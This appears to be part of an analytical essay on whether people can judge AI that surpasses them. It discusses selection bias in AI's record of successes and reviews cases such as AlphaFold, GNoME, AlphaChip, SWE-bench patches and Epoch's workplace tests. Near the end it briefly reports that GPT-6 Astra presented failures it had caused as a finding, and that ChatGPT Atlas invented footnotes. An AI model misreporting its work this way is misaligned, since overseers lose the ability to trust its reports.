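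Still, the mechanism behind the law is well understood, and Wei expects it to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks. If AI surpassed people mainly on tasks where they could already check its work, evaluation would keep pace with AI. General-purpose models complicate this, because developers train them on checkable tasks such as coding and mathematics, and people then ask them for legal advice and business plans. Wei's law concerns how easily developers can train a system on a task, so it doesn't settle how much skill carries over to tasks that nobody trained it on.

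Wei also stresses that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing a check in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics contest trivial to mark, and good test cases let a programmer check code without reading it. A task's verifiability therefore depends partly on whether anyone has thought a check was worth building.

### Which successes people recognise

Some systems pass the first two filters but still don't have a convincing place in the record. In 2023 DeepMind released results from GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals, the kind of material used in batteries and solar panels. According to Kohli, GNoME found 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable, while earlier researchers had identified about 48,000 stable ones by experiment and conventional computation. His team estimated that the release was worth 800 years of scientific progress.

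GNoME met DeepMind's usual conditions. The number of possible materials is enormous, the team had decades of open data, and quantum chemistry provides a measure of stability, though it takes a lot of computation. But a material predicted to be stable may still be difficult or impossible to make, and Kohli says that laboratories must synthesise and test the promising candidates. GNoME may well have surpassed every earlier method of finding useful materials, but it had no equivalent of CASP, and outsiders can't confirm that from its predictions alone.

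This affects reputations as well as scores because, in the experience of Griffin and colleagues, the evaluation methods with the most impact are often those that a research community runs or endorses. Without one, people have to take a developer's word for how good a system is. Recognition is the hardest of the three filters to document, because a success nobody recognised leaves nothing to count. GNoME is visible only because a famous company announced it.

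### AI and the topics scientists study

DeepMind is one company, so its habits could be unusual. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a similar pattern across the natural sciences. The version that *Nature* accepted covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

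The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and checked its results against labels from human experts. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent. A second model placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on related topics lie close together. The researchers repeatedly drew batches of papers that used AI and batches that didn't, and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The typical AI batch covered a region 4.63 per cent narrower. They found this narrowing in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

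Hao and colleagues compared how often scientists used AI on different topics. Use depended on the amount of available data and had almost nothing to do with a topic's popularity, its earlier impact or its priority for funders. They describe scientists as working "under the lamp post", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys there because that is where the light is. Papers citing the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests separate groups of followers around a few popular results.

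The 4.63 per cent difference in breadth is modest, and it does not mean that scientists have dropped one topic in twenty. Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish that AI caused the changes, and their method misses scientists who used AI without mentioning it. Nearly all of these papers use AI as an ordinary tool, with no claim that it outperforms people. The study does give evidence that scientists in general, not only those at DeepMind, apply AI where data is plentiful. Plentiful data is not the same as a clear score, but choosing problems that have one tends to bring the other, as it did with proteins and weather.

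They also found that later papers citing AI studies covered a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics. So AI papers seem to start from a narrower set of topics without narrowing the work that builds on them.

### What biologists did after AlphaFold 2

If success in a measurable field draws more research into its best-measured parts, the selection in the record will strengthen over time. AlphaFold 2 is the best case for testing for this effect, because DeepMind released it on a known date in 2021 and biologists deposit their protein structures in a public archive.

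Mohnen and Gans collected data on 530,495 proteins, fewer than 5 per cent of which had a laboratory structure before AlphaFold 2. For each protein, they calculated the share of its chain that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. They then compared the change in the number of new laboratory structures after the release between proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted well and those it predicted badly. Biologists had often studied the well-predicted proteins more before the release, so they allowed trends to differ by how much people already knew about each protein.

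For a protein that AlphaFold 2 predicted well along its whole length, the number of deposited structures rose by 41 per cent. Further structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent, while first structures of previously unsolved proteins did not rise, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Laboratories deposited more structures showing proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, but fewer from unexplored families and fewer with unfamiliar folds.

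Mohnen and Gans blame the incentives. A laboratory may spend $100,000 or more to solve the structure of a protein very different from any known one, but it gets little credit for improving the next AI system's training data. The structure would also provide a ground truth for testing that system on unfamiliar proteins.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same archive. They grouped its 245,396 structures into families of similar proteins and measured the share of each year's projects that concerned a new family. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the fall stopped after AlphaFold 2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted with confidence and in papers that cited it, with no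 clear break in those that didn't. Biomedical papers that use structures also more often covered genes whose protein structures no laboratory had solved.

Sun and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which scientists move towards projects where AI multiplies their chance of success the most. Suppose AI raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent for a well-known type of protein, a factor of 1.2, and from 5 to 15 per cent for an obscure one, a factor of 3. Some scientists will then switch to the obscure protein. If AI instead raised the first chance to 90 per cent and the second only to 6, they would move towards familiar proteins. On this view, whether a tool narrows science depends on where it adds the most information, and Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 added the most where scientists had known least.

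Some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from how they count. Sun and colleagues treat everything a team deposits on one day as a single project, so 20 versions of a protein with different drugs attached count once if they are submitted together. Mohnen and Gans count every structure, which gives follow-up work more weight. Sun and colleagues also start a new family when proteins are less than 70 per cent similar, so a protein 60 per cent similar to a solved one can count as novel. Mohnen and Gans measure how far each protein is from its nearest solved relative, and would call the same protein a near neighbour.

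The gain of 4.4 points is about the size of three and a half years of the old decline, so it depends on assuming that the decline would have continued. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so they would miss any encouragement that AlphaFold 2 gave to research on all proteins equally. Their evidence is stronger on the types of structure that laboratories now produce, because they classified individual deposits by content.

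If they are right about that, AlphaFold 2 may be making some badly measured questions in biology easier to measure, while leaving unexplored families of proteins with fewer answers than they would have had. The extra structures show proteins in several shapes and bound to small molecules, and CASP's organisers have had trouble finding good answers for these categories.

### Importance, difficulty and data

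DeepMind's staff would dispute that they chose problems because success was easy to show. Kohli writes that the company begins with "root node" problems, which would open up whole new branches of research if solved. He then asks which of those problems, by broad scientific agreement, traditional methods will not solve within a decade. Griffin and colleagues likewise put significance first and suitability for AI second. In Bangalore, Hassabis described AlphaFold as an attempt to solve an extremely hard problem whose solution would have many benefits, especially for drug discovery.

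These accounts come from the company after its successes, but the results partly support them. A team that wanted an easy win would not have picked a problem that biologists had failed to solve for fifty years. But the accounts don't show that DeepMind ignored measurability. Suppose a team lists 100 important problems, 20 of which have a clear score. If it requires both importance and a score, it will end up with the same 20 whichever criterion it applies first. DeepMind's interest in importance explains why the record contains protein structure prediction rather than a trivial puzzle with an equally good score, but it doesn't make the record representative of important problems.

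The history of protein folding is a better argument against pure selection, because the long stall in CASP's results shows that a good measure was not enough. The amount of data also mattered. Hassabis told Manyika that the 150,000 or so protein structures available to his team were "just about enough". With half as many, there might still be no superhuman system for predicting protein structure, even with an excellent contest.

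Some of the success that verifier's law attributes to measurement may therefore be due to data and simulators. The three are hard to separate because they usually occur together, but a few cases help. RNA structure prediction has a score but little data, and AI has not succeeded at it. Formal mathematics also had a score and little data, but Lean could check any new proof immediately, so AlphaProof could generate its own examples, whereas a new RNA prediction has to be tested in a laboratory. A quick check can thus make up for missing data if it works on new answers, which the protein archive could not check.

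The opposite case, a field with plenty of data but no agreed score, would be even more informative. Language models have learned from a great many political speeches, novels and legal arguments. If one had surpassed the best speechwriters, that would show that superhuman performance doesn't require a clear score. But nobody could establish that it had surpassed them without an accepted way to compare speeches.

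## How much does selection weaken the inference?

Measurable fields make up most of the record partly because developers preferred them. This weakens the inference to other fields by an amount that depends on how strict the selection was. A calculation with invented numbers helps show which assumptions most affect the answer.

### Ten fish and a net

Suppose Ann thinks that every fish in a lake is longer than 10 cm, and Ben thinks that only half of them are. They net ten fish, all longer than 10 cm. This result was certain if Ann is right, but had a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, if Ben is right. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 1,024, which measures how strongly the catch favours Ann's view. An onlooker updates by multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio, so someone who had thought Ben 100 times more likely than Ann to be right should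 now think Ann about 10 times more likely than Ben.

If the mesh lets any fish shorter than 10 cm escape, the net would have brought up ten long fish whoever was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* uses a fishing net as one of its examples of a selection effect. Kotzen writes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers accept that people should reason from their complete evidence, which often includes how they collected it. They disagree about how to apply this rule.

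### The same calculation for AI's record

Suppose there are 100 fields in which AI might surpass people, and 20 of them are measurable. Under the "general" hypothesis, people can usually still judge AI's work after it has surpassed them. Under the "artifact" hypothesis, they can do so mainly in the measurable fields, and the record looks good because developers worked in those fields.

| Hypothesis | Measurable fields in which judgement stays accurate | Other fields in which judgement stays accurate |
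|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 80% |
| Artifact | 90% | 10% |

If a record consists of ten well-measured successes, all from measurable fields, its probability is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the record is not evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

Suppose instead that each success has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to one of the other fields. The chance that any one success is well measured is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 under the general hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 under the artifact hypothesis. For ten successes, the likelihood ratio is (0.89/0.82)^10, or about 2.3. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 70 per cent confident in the general hypothesis.

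If developers had chosen their fields at random, the two chances would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The ratio would be (0.82/0.26)^10, or about 97,000, which would be enough to convince almost anyone.

So the same ten successes can be worthless as evidence or close to conclusive. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* treats selection effects as a matter of degree, because how people collect observations affects how well those observations distinguish between hypotheses. The percentages here are illustrative, since nobody has counted the fields or knows how often judgement would fail in them. But the real record is much closer to the first two cases than to the third.

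### What the answer depends on

The strength of the inference depends heavily on how people classify the fields. One success that certainly came from one of the other fields would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is more than ten successes provide when each has only a 10 per cent chance of coming from one. Protein structure prediction is hard to classify. It had no blind test before CASP, so anyone who classifies fields by how they looked before anyone built a measure might put it with the other 80, and the record would then favour the general hypothesis quite strongly. But laboratories were already producing the answers, which makes it one of the easier cases among the hard ones.

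The opposite mistake is to call a field measurable whenever evaluation has succeeded there. Every success would then come from a measurable field by definition, so no evidence could count against the artifact hypothesis. To avoid this, people would have to classify fields by features they can see beforehand, such as how long it takes to check an answer and whether experts agree on what a good answer is.

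Raising a ratio to the tenth power also treats the ten successes as independent, but one company built most of the systems and reused its methods. If the ten were worth only three independent successes, the ratio of 97,000 would fall to about 31 and the ratio of 2.3 to about 1.3. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in AI safety. Ten papers may each give evidence that a model is safe, but if all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, a reader who counts them as independent will be far too confident.

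The calculation also makes a less obvious assumption, that a success people could not judge would have entered the record as a badly measured one. More probably it would have stayed out. In that case the record was certain to contain only well-measured successes, just as a coarse net catches only long fish, and the only information left is which fields appear in it.

Suppose again that developers chose fields at random. Under the general hypothesis, 64 of every 82 recorded successes would come from the other fields, compared with 8 of every 26 under the artifact hypothesis. Ten recorded successes with none from the other fields would therefore favour the artifact hypothesis by the same factor of 97,000. If developers picked measurable fields nine times in ten, that record would still favour the artifact hypothesis, but only by a factor of 2.3. With that selection, if one of the ten successes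 came from the other fields, the record would instead favour the general hypothesis by a factor of about 3.5.

This version assumes that, once developers try, training works equally well in fields with and without a score. If training rarely works without a score, the absence of superhuman diplomats from the record is weaker evidence about whether anyone could recognise them.

### One cause behind both successes

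A trusted check that is easy to run helps developers train a system and helps outsiders judge it. The check is a common cause in the statistical sense, so it makes superhuman AI and accurate evaluation turn up together even if neither affects the other.

Suppose the artifact hypothesis is true, and AI surpasses people in 15 of the 20 measurable fields and 4 of the other 80. People would judge it accurately in about 14 of those 19 fields (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 4), or 73 per cent, but in only 26 per cent of all 100 fields. Even an observer who knew about all 19, including those where judgement had failed, would greatly overestimate how often people judge AI accurately in the other 81.

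Economists met this problem in wage data. Heckman (1977) points out in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* that researchers who want to know what women could earn see wages only for women who have jobs. As a result, having children can appear to affect wages when it doesn't. Suppose half of all women are offered $10 an hour and half are offered $20, whether or not they have children. Women without children accept either offer, while mothers accept only $20. Among women at work, mothers earn $20 on average and the others earn $15, so children seem to raise wages by a third. This happens because the $10 offers that mothers refused are missing from the data.

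The record of AI systems could mislead in the same way. Surpassing the judges doesn't seem to put a system at a disadvantage, but developers may have turned down the fields where it would.

Heckman wrote the distortion as an extra term:

average in the sample = true average + (σ₁₂/√σ₂₂) × λ

For wages, σ₁₂ measures how strongly the unexplained parts of a woman's wage and of her decision to work vary together, and σ₂₂ measures how much the unexplained part of the decision varies. If the two unexplained parts are unrelated, σ₁₂ is zero and the sample is unbiased, however small it is. λ grows as the chance of getting into the sample shrinks. With the normal distributions that Heckman assumed, λ is about 0.2 when nine people in ten are in the sample, 0.8 when half are, and 1.75 when one in ten is.

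For AI, σ₁₂ would be zero if developers had chosen fields for reasons unrelated to how easily the results could be checked, but their own accounts rule that out. λ is presumably large, because AI has not yet surpassed people in most of the work they do.

Heckman's method removes the bias by estimating λ for each person and including it in the analysis. This requires information about people outside the sample, such as the ages and families of women without jobs. He called a sample "censored" if the data allow such an estimate and "truncated" if they don't. AI's record is truncated because it lacks a count of all the systems, like the one Wald had of his planes, so people can work out the bias's probable direction but not its size.

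### Countries that grew fast

Political scientists call a cruder form of this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives the example of scholars who studied a few developing countries that industrialised quickly, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five had tightly controlled trade unions, so many scholars concluded that controlling workers helps an economy grow.

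Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, using American government reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries, greater repression went with faster growth, and a straight line through the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). In a much larger set of developing countries, which included many slow-growing ones that had also repressed their workers, r² was 0.07 and greater repression went with slightly slower growth.

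The researchers who studied the East Asian countries were specialists in the region and had not chosen them for their growth. But incomes there had grown by 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region still meant choosing fast-growing countries.

The record of AI systems has both faults. A system enters it only if people have managed to measure its success, which is like picking countries by their growth. DeepMind's preference for problems with a clear objective is more like picking East Asian countries, because it selects for something correlated with the outcome.

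Geddes's test compared only two variables, and she allowed that labour repression might still turn out to matter once researchers took other causes into account. The artifact hypothesis is in a similar position, since showing that the sample is biased doesn't show that the general hypothesis is false. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, adds that these debates sometimes get bogged down in misunderstandings about the dependent variable. That can happen here. A list of triumphs may be good evidence about whether AI can surpass people, and it is a biased sample mainly for the further question of whether people can still judge AI afterwards.

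### What survives the correction

Selection does not weaken the claim that a system can surpass its evaluators and still be evaluated well. A single well-measured superhuman system is enough to show this, however developers chose the field.

Geddes also thought that cases picked by their outcome were ideal for studying in detail how that outcome comes about. The record is useful for this, and it shows that judges in each field had a ground truth, so they did not need the skill they were judging. An account of why evaluation would fail in diplomacy or strategy should therefore point to the lack of a ground truth, and not just to the gap in skill between the AI and its judges.

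However, a more capable system may be better at finding loopholes in a check, as AlphaEvolve did with its polygon, and the gap in ability then makes measurement less reliable even where a ground truth exists.

### If AI surpasses people only where they can check it

Optimists can accept everything so far and still keep their conclusion. Suppose the filter limits what AI can do, not just what people notice, because developers can train superhuman systems only where success is easy to check. Evaluation would then be guaranteed to keep pace. The 80 other fields would be irrelevant, because AI would never become superhuman in them.

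This is a good reply, and Wei's verifier's law offers a mechanism for it. It also weakens the artifact hypothesis. Even if people can judge superhuman work in only 10 per cent of the other fields, that limit does not matter if no superhuman work appears there.

Wei's law is too weak to support the reply, though. The reply works only if AI stays below the human level wherever checking is hard. AI could have the jagged edge that Wei expects and still become better than people at many hard-to-check tasks, only later.

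The inference could go wrong for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive for a person to verify, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the "Runaway Risk Zone" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The optimists' reply amounts to saying that no tasks fall in this zone.

Catalini and colleagues think the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify will grow. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verifying it depends on an expert's pay and experience and on how long the truth takes to emerge, which may be milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a new company. More computing power does little to shorten the wait for the investment. The model is theoretical, and its pessimistic conclusion follows largely from how the economists defined the two costs. They do note, and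 the optimists would agree, that the first widely used AI products were things like chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

The two sides' underlying disagreement is about transfer, or whether abilities that a system gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that nobody can check well. A system trained on proofs and software might learn to plan, notice its own mistakes and keep track of a long argument, all of which would help it draft a trade policy. Suppose AI has already surpassed people in all 20 measurable fields, and transfer then takes it past them in some of the others. With the earlier percentages, people would judge it accurately in the following share of the fields where it is superhuman.

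| Other fields in which AI surpasses people | If the general hypothesis is true | If the artifact hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 of 80 | 87% | 67% |
| 20 of 80 | 85% | 50% |
| 40 of 80 | 83% | 37% |
| 80 of 80 | 82% | 26% |

With no transfer, the two hypotheses lead to the same answer and selection does no harm. But if the artifact hypothesis is true, transfer to even a quarter of the other fields would leave people unable to judge half of AI's superhuman work. They might not notice, because the record would still contain only the well-measured half.

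AI systems could also reach the other fields without transfer. Developers already train chatbots on open-ended requests without ground truth, using a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. But this trains the system to win approval, so in a field where people are poor judges it may get better at seeming right without becoming more accurate. That would fall short of superhuman work as the record defines it, but this would not help people who could not tell the difference.

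### What evidence of transfer would look like

Transfer is hard to test because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, it can't be measured directly on tasks whose results nobody can evaluate. Researchers need tasks that are hard for the people or programs doing the training to check, but that someone else can grade.

They also need a fair comparison. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained three copies of one small language model in the same way, one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that call for broad knowledge, and then tested each copy in all three areas. Any difference between the copies had to come from what they had been trained on. Training on mathematics improved performance on code and vice versa, but neither improved performance on legal, medical or financial questions.

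It is easy to choose the wrong test tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that practice on 1,700 checkable programming tasks improved a model's scores on six other benchmarks. The gains are real, but the tasks in those benchmarks are also checkable, so any amount of such transfer is compatible with the optimists' reply.

Open-ended tasks again raise the problem of who judges the answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and its score on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3 to 29.9. Training it on conversation raised the score to 61.2. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better than about 30, so in this case more of the same training didn't increase transfer. But the score is the share of replies that another AI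 model preferred to a rival's, and a judge's preference may stop tracking quality once the writer is better than the judge.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to improve marking. Researchers can take tasks that require an expert to judge and test how well laypeople judge them. Or they can use research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so that the testers know the outcome and the model doesn't.

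The second idea suggests what result would be convincing. Developers would train one copy of a model heavily on mathematics and code and give another copy no such training. They would then show both the early notes from a few hundred research projects and ask which lines of work would succeed. If the trained copy chose better than the untrained one, its practice on checkable tasks would have transferred. If it also chose better than the scientists who ran the projects, it would have surpassed people at a kind of judgement that nobody could check when the scientists made it, and the optimists could no longer say that evaluation keeps pace by construction. The test only works for questions that eventually get an answer, and some policy questions never do.

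## How does evaluation fare on tasks that were not chosen for being measurable?

Some AI systems are missing from the record because specialists never agreed that they had surpassed anyone, even though their developers had scores to report. Others do work that has no agreed score, such as planning research, and people have begun to grade them by hand. Both groups are comparison cases that a record of successes leaves out.

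### Chip layouts that outsiders could not rerun

Engineers designing a chip must arrange its large blocks, many of them memory, so that the connecting wires are short, which saves power and lets the chip run faster. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. Their program placed the blocks one at a time, like moves in a board game, and received a score at the end. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google used such layouts in its own AI chips, later named the system AlphaChip, and called the layouts superhuman.

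Specialised software can take many hours to calculate how a finished chip will perform, so the program learned from a proxy, a quick estimate of wire length and crowding.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's result. They rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and ran it on chip designs that other researchers can obtain. Human experts and a commercial program generally did better than Google's method. So did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

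Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. They said the team had skipped the program's practice on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, and stopped training too soon. They also said the test designs were out of date. In 2023 *Nature* had added a warning to the original article that critics had questioned its claims. A year later it published an addendum from Google's team and let the article stand. At the end of 2024 the two sides still disagreed.

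Chip layout has a ground truth, since engineers can measure how much power a chip uses. But Google's best evidence concerned its own chips, whose designs are confidential. When outsiders tested other designs, Google's team could object to the designs or to how the outsiders had run AlphaChip. The protein structure contest avoids this problem because each group runs its own method on the same targets. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is some evidence that its layouts are good, but it doesn't show that they are better than the alternatives.

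### How new is a new crystal?

GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding crystals, also had a clear score, explained in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known substances.

Suppose chemists know of an element A and a compound AB. Relative to the pure elements, A has an energy of 0 per atom and AB has −1. Someone proposes a new crystal, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead separate into two atoms of A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of −0.5 per atom. The new crystal is therefore stable if its energy is −0.6 per atom, but at −0.4 it would tend to break up.

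Whether a crystal counts as stable also depends on which substances are on the list. If someone later finds A₂B with an energy of −0.9, the four atoms could form A and A₂B, which average −0.675, and the crystal at −0.6 no longer counts as stable. GNoME therefore has two headline numbers. About 2.2 million of its crystals were stable compared with the substances researchers already knew, but only about 380,000 remained stable after the team added GNoME's own discoveries to the list.

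The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri examined GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They thought the method was promising but found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which made them impractical for uses such as batteries. They also argued that a compound becomes a material only when someone has shown that it does something useful, so GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds rather than materials.

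A related dispute showed how hard it is to tell whether a substance is new, even after a laboratory has made it. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made more than 40 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. One common problem was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions, whereas in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random. A crystal predicted to be new may therefore be a known material with this kind of disorder.

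Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted. That is good evidence that some predictions were right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other structures chemists had tried and failed to make. The energy calculation measures stability well enough, and the dispute is about how much one can infer from a structure's stability about its novelty and usefulness.

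### Fast programs and slow rivals

Fluid simulation looks like a better case for AI, because the equations are known and anyone can calculate a prediction's error against a careful solution. Even so, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports widespread unfair comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 76 articles that reported beating a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 of them (79 per cent) had used a weak baseline.

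The usual fault is to compare an AI model with a standard program run at much higher accuracy. A standard program divides space into small cells and time into short steps. Suppose it takes 1,024 seconds on a very fine grid, while an AI model takes one second but makes an error of 1 per cent. The AI model appears to be 1,024 times faster, but the standard program would also run faster if it were allowed more error. Making the cells four times wider in each of three dimensions cuts their number by a factor of 64, and the program can usually take steps four times longer, so the work falls by a factor of 256. The coarse run then takes four seconds, and if its error is also about 1 per cent, the AI model is really only four times faster.

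McGreivy and Hakim therefore ask researchers to compare their methods with efficient rivals, at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also read the abstracts of 232 articles on using machine learning to solve partial differential equations. About 95 per cent reported only positive results, and none reported only negative ones. Most failures were missing from the literature, another case of survivorship bias.

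In weather forecasting, ECMWF's staff ran the physics-based forecasts and had good reason to make them accurate. The fluid researchers usually ran both their own method and the rival one. Accurate scoring could not show whether the rival method had been run well, so the articles looked like successes until someone checked it or reran the comparison.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has plenty of automatic checks, but they don't cover everything programmers care about. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who run those projects would accept the patches.

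METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, covering 95 of its problems. They reviewed 296 patches by five Anthropic and OpenAI models released between 2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, to check the maintainers' consistency.

The maintainers accepted about 68 per cent of these human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 out of 100. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic ones. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different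 parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

Tests can also be too strict. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warned that the tests attached to a patch may check for one solution and reject other valid ones. METR checked a small sample of failed patches for this error and found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 problems. The tests METR studied were mainly too lenient.

METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The maintainers' scores seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference more than halved and lost statistical significance when METR counted only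 the best model at each date.

Maintainers' rejection of some human patches suggests that their judgment is an imperfect standard. They judged about 85 per cent of these rejected patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. NeurIPS reviewers similarly disagreed about which papers were outstanding. When experts reject a third of the work that other experts accepted, they can still detect a large gap between people and AI, but they will struggle to detect a small one.

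### Epoch's attempt to replace its own staff

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to grade whole pieces of office work. In its first, small attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own job. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable, but after about forty comments the researcher still preferred to start from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article onto a publishing site but invented the footnotes. The researcher argued that automatic benchmarks can only contain clean, closed tasks, and that people should accept some loss of rigour to learn how AI performs on other tasks.

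*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported on a larger version. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models received 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee, and got one attempt with no help. Epoch's staff then checked the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and the work on every task would have needed to be rejected or revised.

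Some of the errors would have been hard to notice from the finished report alone. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested two of the newest models, which roughly tied on this index, and found them 17 points apart when people graded their work.

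| Model | Tested | Capabilities index | Requirements met, graded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

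Epoch's grades partly reflect its house style, so another employer might rank the models differently. The sample is also small, with one attempt at each of 11 tasks. But the average gap of 17 points adds up to 187 across those tasks, and a single task can contribute at most 100, so one lucky result could not produce the whole gap. Someone who saw only the index would have thought the two models were interchangeable.

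### Ideas that outrun the laboratory

In science, the experiment is often the slow part of evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes AI agents that make ideas abundant and easy to produce, while tests remain slow and expensive. It concludes that this gap is widening in most disciplines. Mathematics and computer science are exceptions because a computer can do much of the checking.

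The essay's best-known example comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, without giving it the team's unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the top one matched the team's finding that genetic material in the bacteria takes tails from viruses and uses them to enter new species.

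This was a good test because Penadés already knew the answer and Co-Scientist did not. But it was easier than it sounds, since his group had shown in a 2023 paper that this genetic material takes tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to connect that fact with the material's movement between species.

Gary Peltz at Stanford ran a test whose answer nobody knew. He was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and he picked two while Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. If two of the five drugs work and the five were divided at random, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is 3/10, so luck could easily explain the result. Establishing that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz would take many such contests, each requiring laboratory work.

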